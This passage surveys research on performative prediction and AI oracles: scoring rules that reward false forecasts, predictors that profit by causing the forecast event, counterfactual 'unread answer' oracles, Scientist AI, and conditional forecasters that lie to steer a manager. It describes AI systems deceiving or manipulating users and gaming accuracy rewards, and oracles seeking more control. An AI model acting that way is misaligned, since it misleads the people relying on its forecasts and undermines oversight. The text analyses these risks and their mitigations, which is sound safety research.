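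Retraining wouldn't expose the problem here, because it would converge to 0.5, which is honest but has the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example in which methods for finding stable points reach one that maximises the error. If people in the present example reacted less strongly, with a slope below 0.5 instead of 0.6 and the same fixed point, announcing 0.5 would give the lowest error.

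In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain has an expected error of 0.054, lower than that of either honest forecast, a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. An AI system that maximised a reward for accuracy and knew how depositors would react would therefore announce that a run is certain, which would cause one 94.6 per cent of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a false forecast in some cases, even when only one forecast would be accurate. They also show, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, that the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

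The size of the lie depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Under their bound for squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring announcement differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of *f* times the announcement's distance from 0.5. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.72 + 0.1*p*, so that announcing 0.8 would be accurate. The best-scoring announcement is 0.8375, which makes the true probability about 0.804. The forecaster therefore exaggerates by about 3.4 percentage points, the most the bound allows.

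Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random reactions to forecasts, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.1. These reactions came from a simple model, so the figure doesn't show how much real forecasts would mislead.

If there are only two outcomes and a limit on how strongly people react, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But such a rule has to punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With a slope of 0.6 and a maximum error of one percentage point, an exponential rule of the kind they use would punish mistakes about 22,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error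 arbitrarily small for every possible reaction of a given strength.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and describes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where the forecaster may be audited. Another approach is to treat the world's response as fixed when choosing each forecast, then update that response and repeat. Like retraining, this can lead to honest forecasts, and it never rewards the predictor for choosing one accurate forecast over another. A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much.

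### Causing the event you forecast

A predictor may also be able to improve its score by influencing the outcome. If it honestly announces a probability of *p*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). If it can force the event to happen, it can announce 1 and have no error. This reduces its expected error by 0.21 when *p* is 0.7, but by only 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the motive to intervene, just as it weakens the motive to observe outcomes to improve accuracy.

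The incentive to force an event disappears only when the outcome is already certain, so a predictor that only maximizes its score will always prefer to force uncertain events if there is no penalty for doing so. A small penalty can greatly reduce how often it interferes. If interfering subtracts 0.05 from its score, it will force an event only if the event's probability is between about 0.053 and 0.947.

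*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers human forecasters with similar motives. A market for bets on terrorist attacks might reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch on time might reward an employee for delaying it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo look for rewards that never make it profitable to cause an outcome the organiser doesn't want.

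A simple rule of this kind starts by paying an employee 1 minus the squared error of her forecast probability, *p*, that the launch will fail. Failure then pays her 2*p* − 1 more than success, so she could profit from sabotage if *p* is above 1/2. The company can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 whenever the launch succeeds, so that failure never pays her more than success. Because the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, she still has a reason to report honestly, provided that her report doesn't affect the launch.

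Shi and colleagues show that with *n* forecasters, the organiser may have to pay roughly *n* times as much for this protection in the worst case. Under the simple rule, the organiser would have to offer the bonus to anyone who could sabotage the launch.

The bonus also fails to keep forecasters honest if the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of failure, perhaps because pessimistic forecasts discourage the staff. With the bonus, the employee does best by announcing that failure is impossible, although its probability is then 0.2. She now pushes the launch in the direction the company wants, but her forecast is still false.

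### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Researchers have proposed making powerful AI systems safer by allowing them only to answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. A capable one might manipulate its users into giving it more control.

One proposal is to reward the system only for answers that nobody reads. After the system answers a question, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the system for accuracy. Otherwise, the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

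Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the network learns to answer 6, but once people read this, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only for forecasts that nobody read.

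Whether it is a defect for a prediction to assume that nobody will hear it depends on what the prediction is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because we act on them. "The town will lose 1,000 units if nobody hears this" is a useful flood warning. A driver deciding whether to set out after everyone has heard the forecast gets much less help from "There is a 90 per cent chance of a jam if nobody hears this."

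The method has other drawbacks. Users have to do without the hidden answers, which may include urgent warnings. They also can't ask a second system the same question, because the first might predict what would happen after people read the second system's answer. The automatic process must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The system also learns only from hidden answers, so if it makes one forecast a day and the device hides one in 1,000, it gets one training example about every three years.

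Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting a system to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". This limits how the system can influence its readers, but it can still choose an answer because announcing that answer will make it true.

### AI systems built only to predict

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. Other AI systems could submit their plans to it, and any plan to which it assigned too high a probability of harm would not go ahead.

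A system that only fits theories to existing data gets no reward for causing a bank run, so it may avoid the motive to cause one, which a reward for accuracy creates. But if a newspaper asks it for a forecast to print, it still has to answer, and having no goals doesn't help it choose between a 0.1 and a 0.9 probability of a run. It could instead explain what would happen after each announcement and let people choose which one to make. It would then need to know the effects of each announcement as well as make a forecast.

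A system that gives conditional answers and is rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to push its users towards actions with more predictable results, as Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose a manager will launch whichever of two products is more likely to succeed. Product A has a 60 per cent chance and product B a 10 per cent chance. If the system reports this honestly, she launches A and the system's expected squared error is 0.24. If it falsely claims that A has only a 5 per cent chance, she launches B, so the claim about A is never tested and the system's expected error falls to 0.09.

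Hudson's solution is to make AI systems compete. If two equally well-informed systems forecast both products and each is rewarded only for being more accurate than the other, neither gains by steering the manager towards B, because both can forecast B equally well. A system that lied about A would also risk losing badly if the manager launched A anyway. However, a system that knew more than its rival about B might still gain by steering her towards it.

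If a predictor checks other systems' plans and its forecast of harm stops one, nobody sees whether that plan would have caused harm. The people running the check could learn how often it misses dangerous plans, but not how often it blocks safe ones, unless they sometimes tested blocked plans in a simulation or another safe setting.

A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that pursues one. A short program could query it for the act most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that act and repeat. Defenders of the design can reply that someone would at least have to build such a system deliberately, and that the predictor's operators could restrict who may query it and what they may ask.

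*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a question-answering system would stay isolated, since building one would be evidence that others could be built. It also cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 argument that isolation offers little protection if the system's aims conflict with its users'. Even an honest system has limited resources, so its builders have to decide whose questions it will answer. Advice that lets one country defend itself against an attacker might also let that country sabotage the attacker first.
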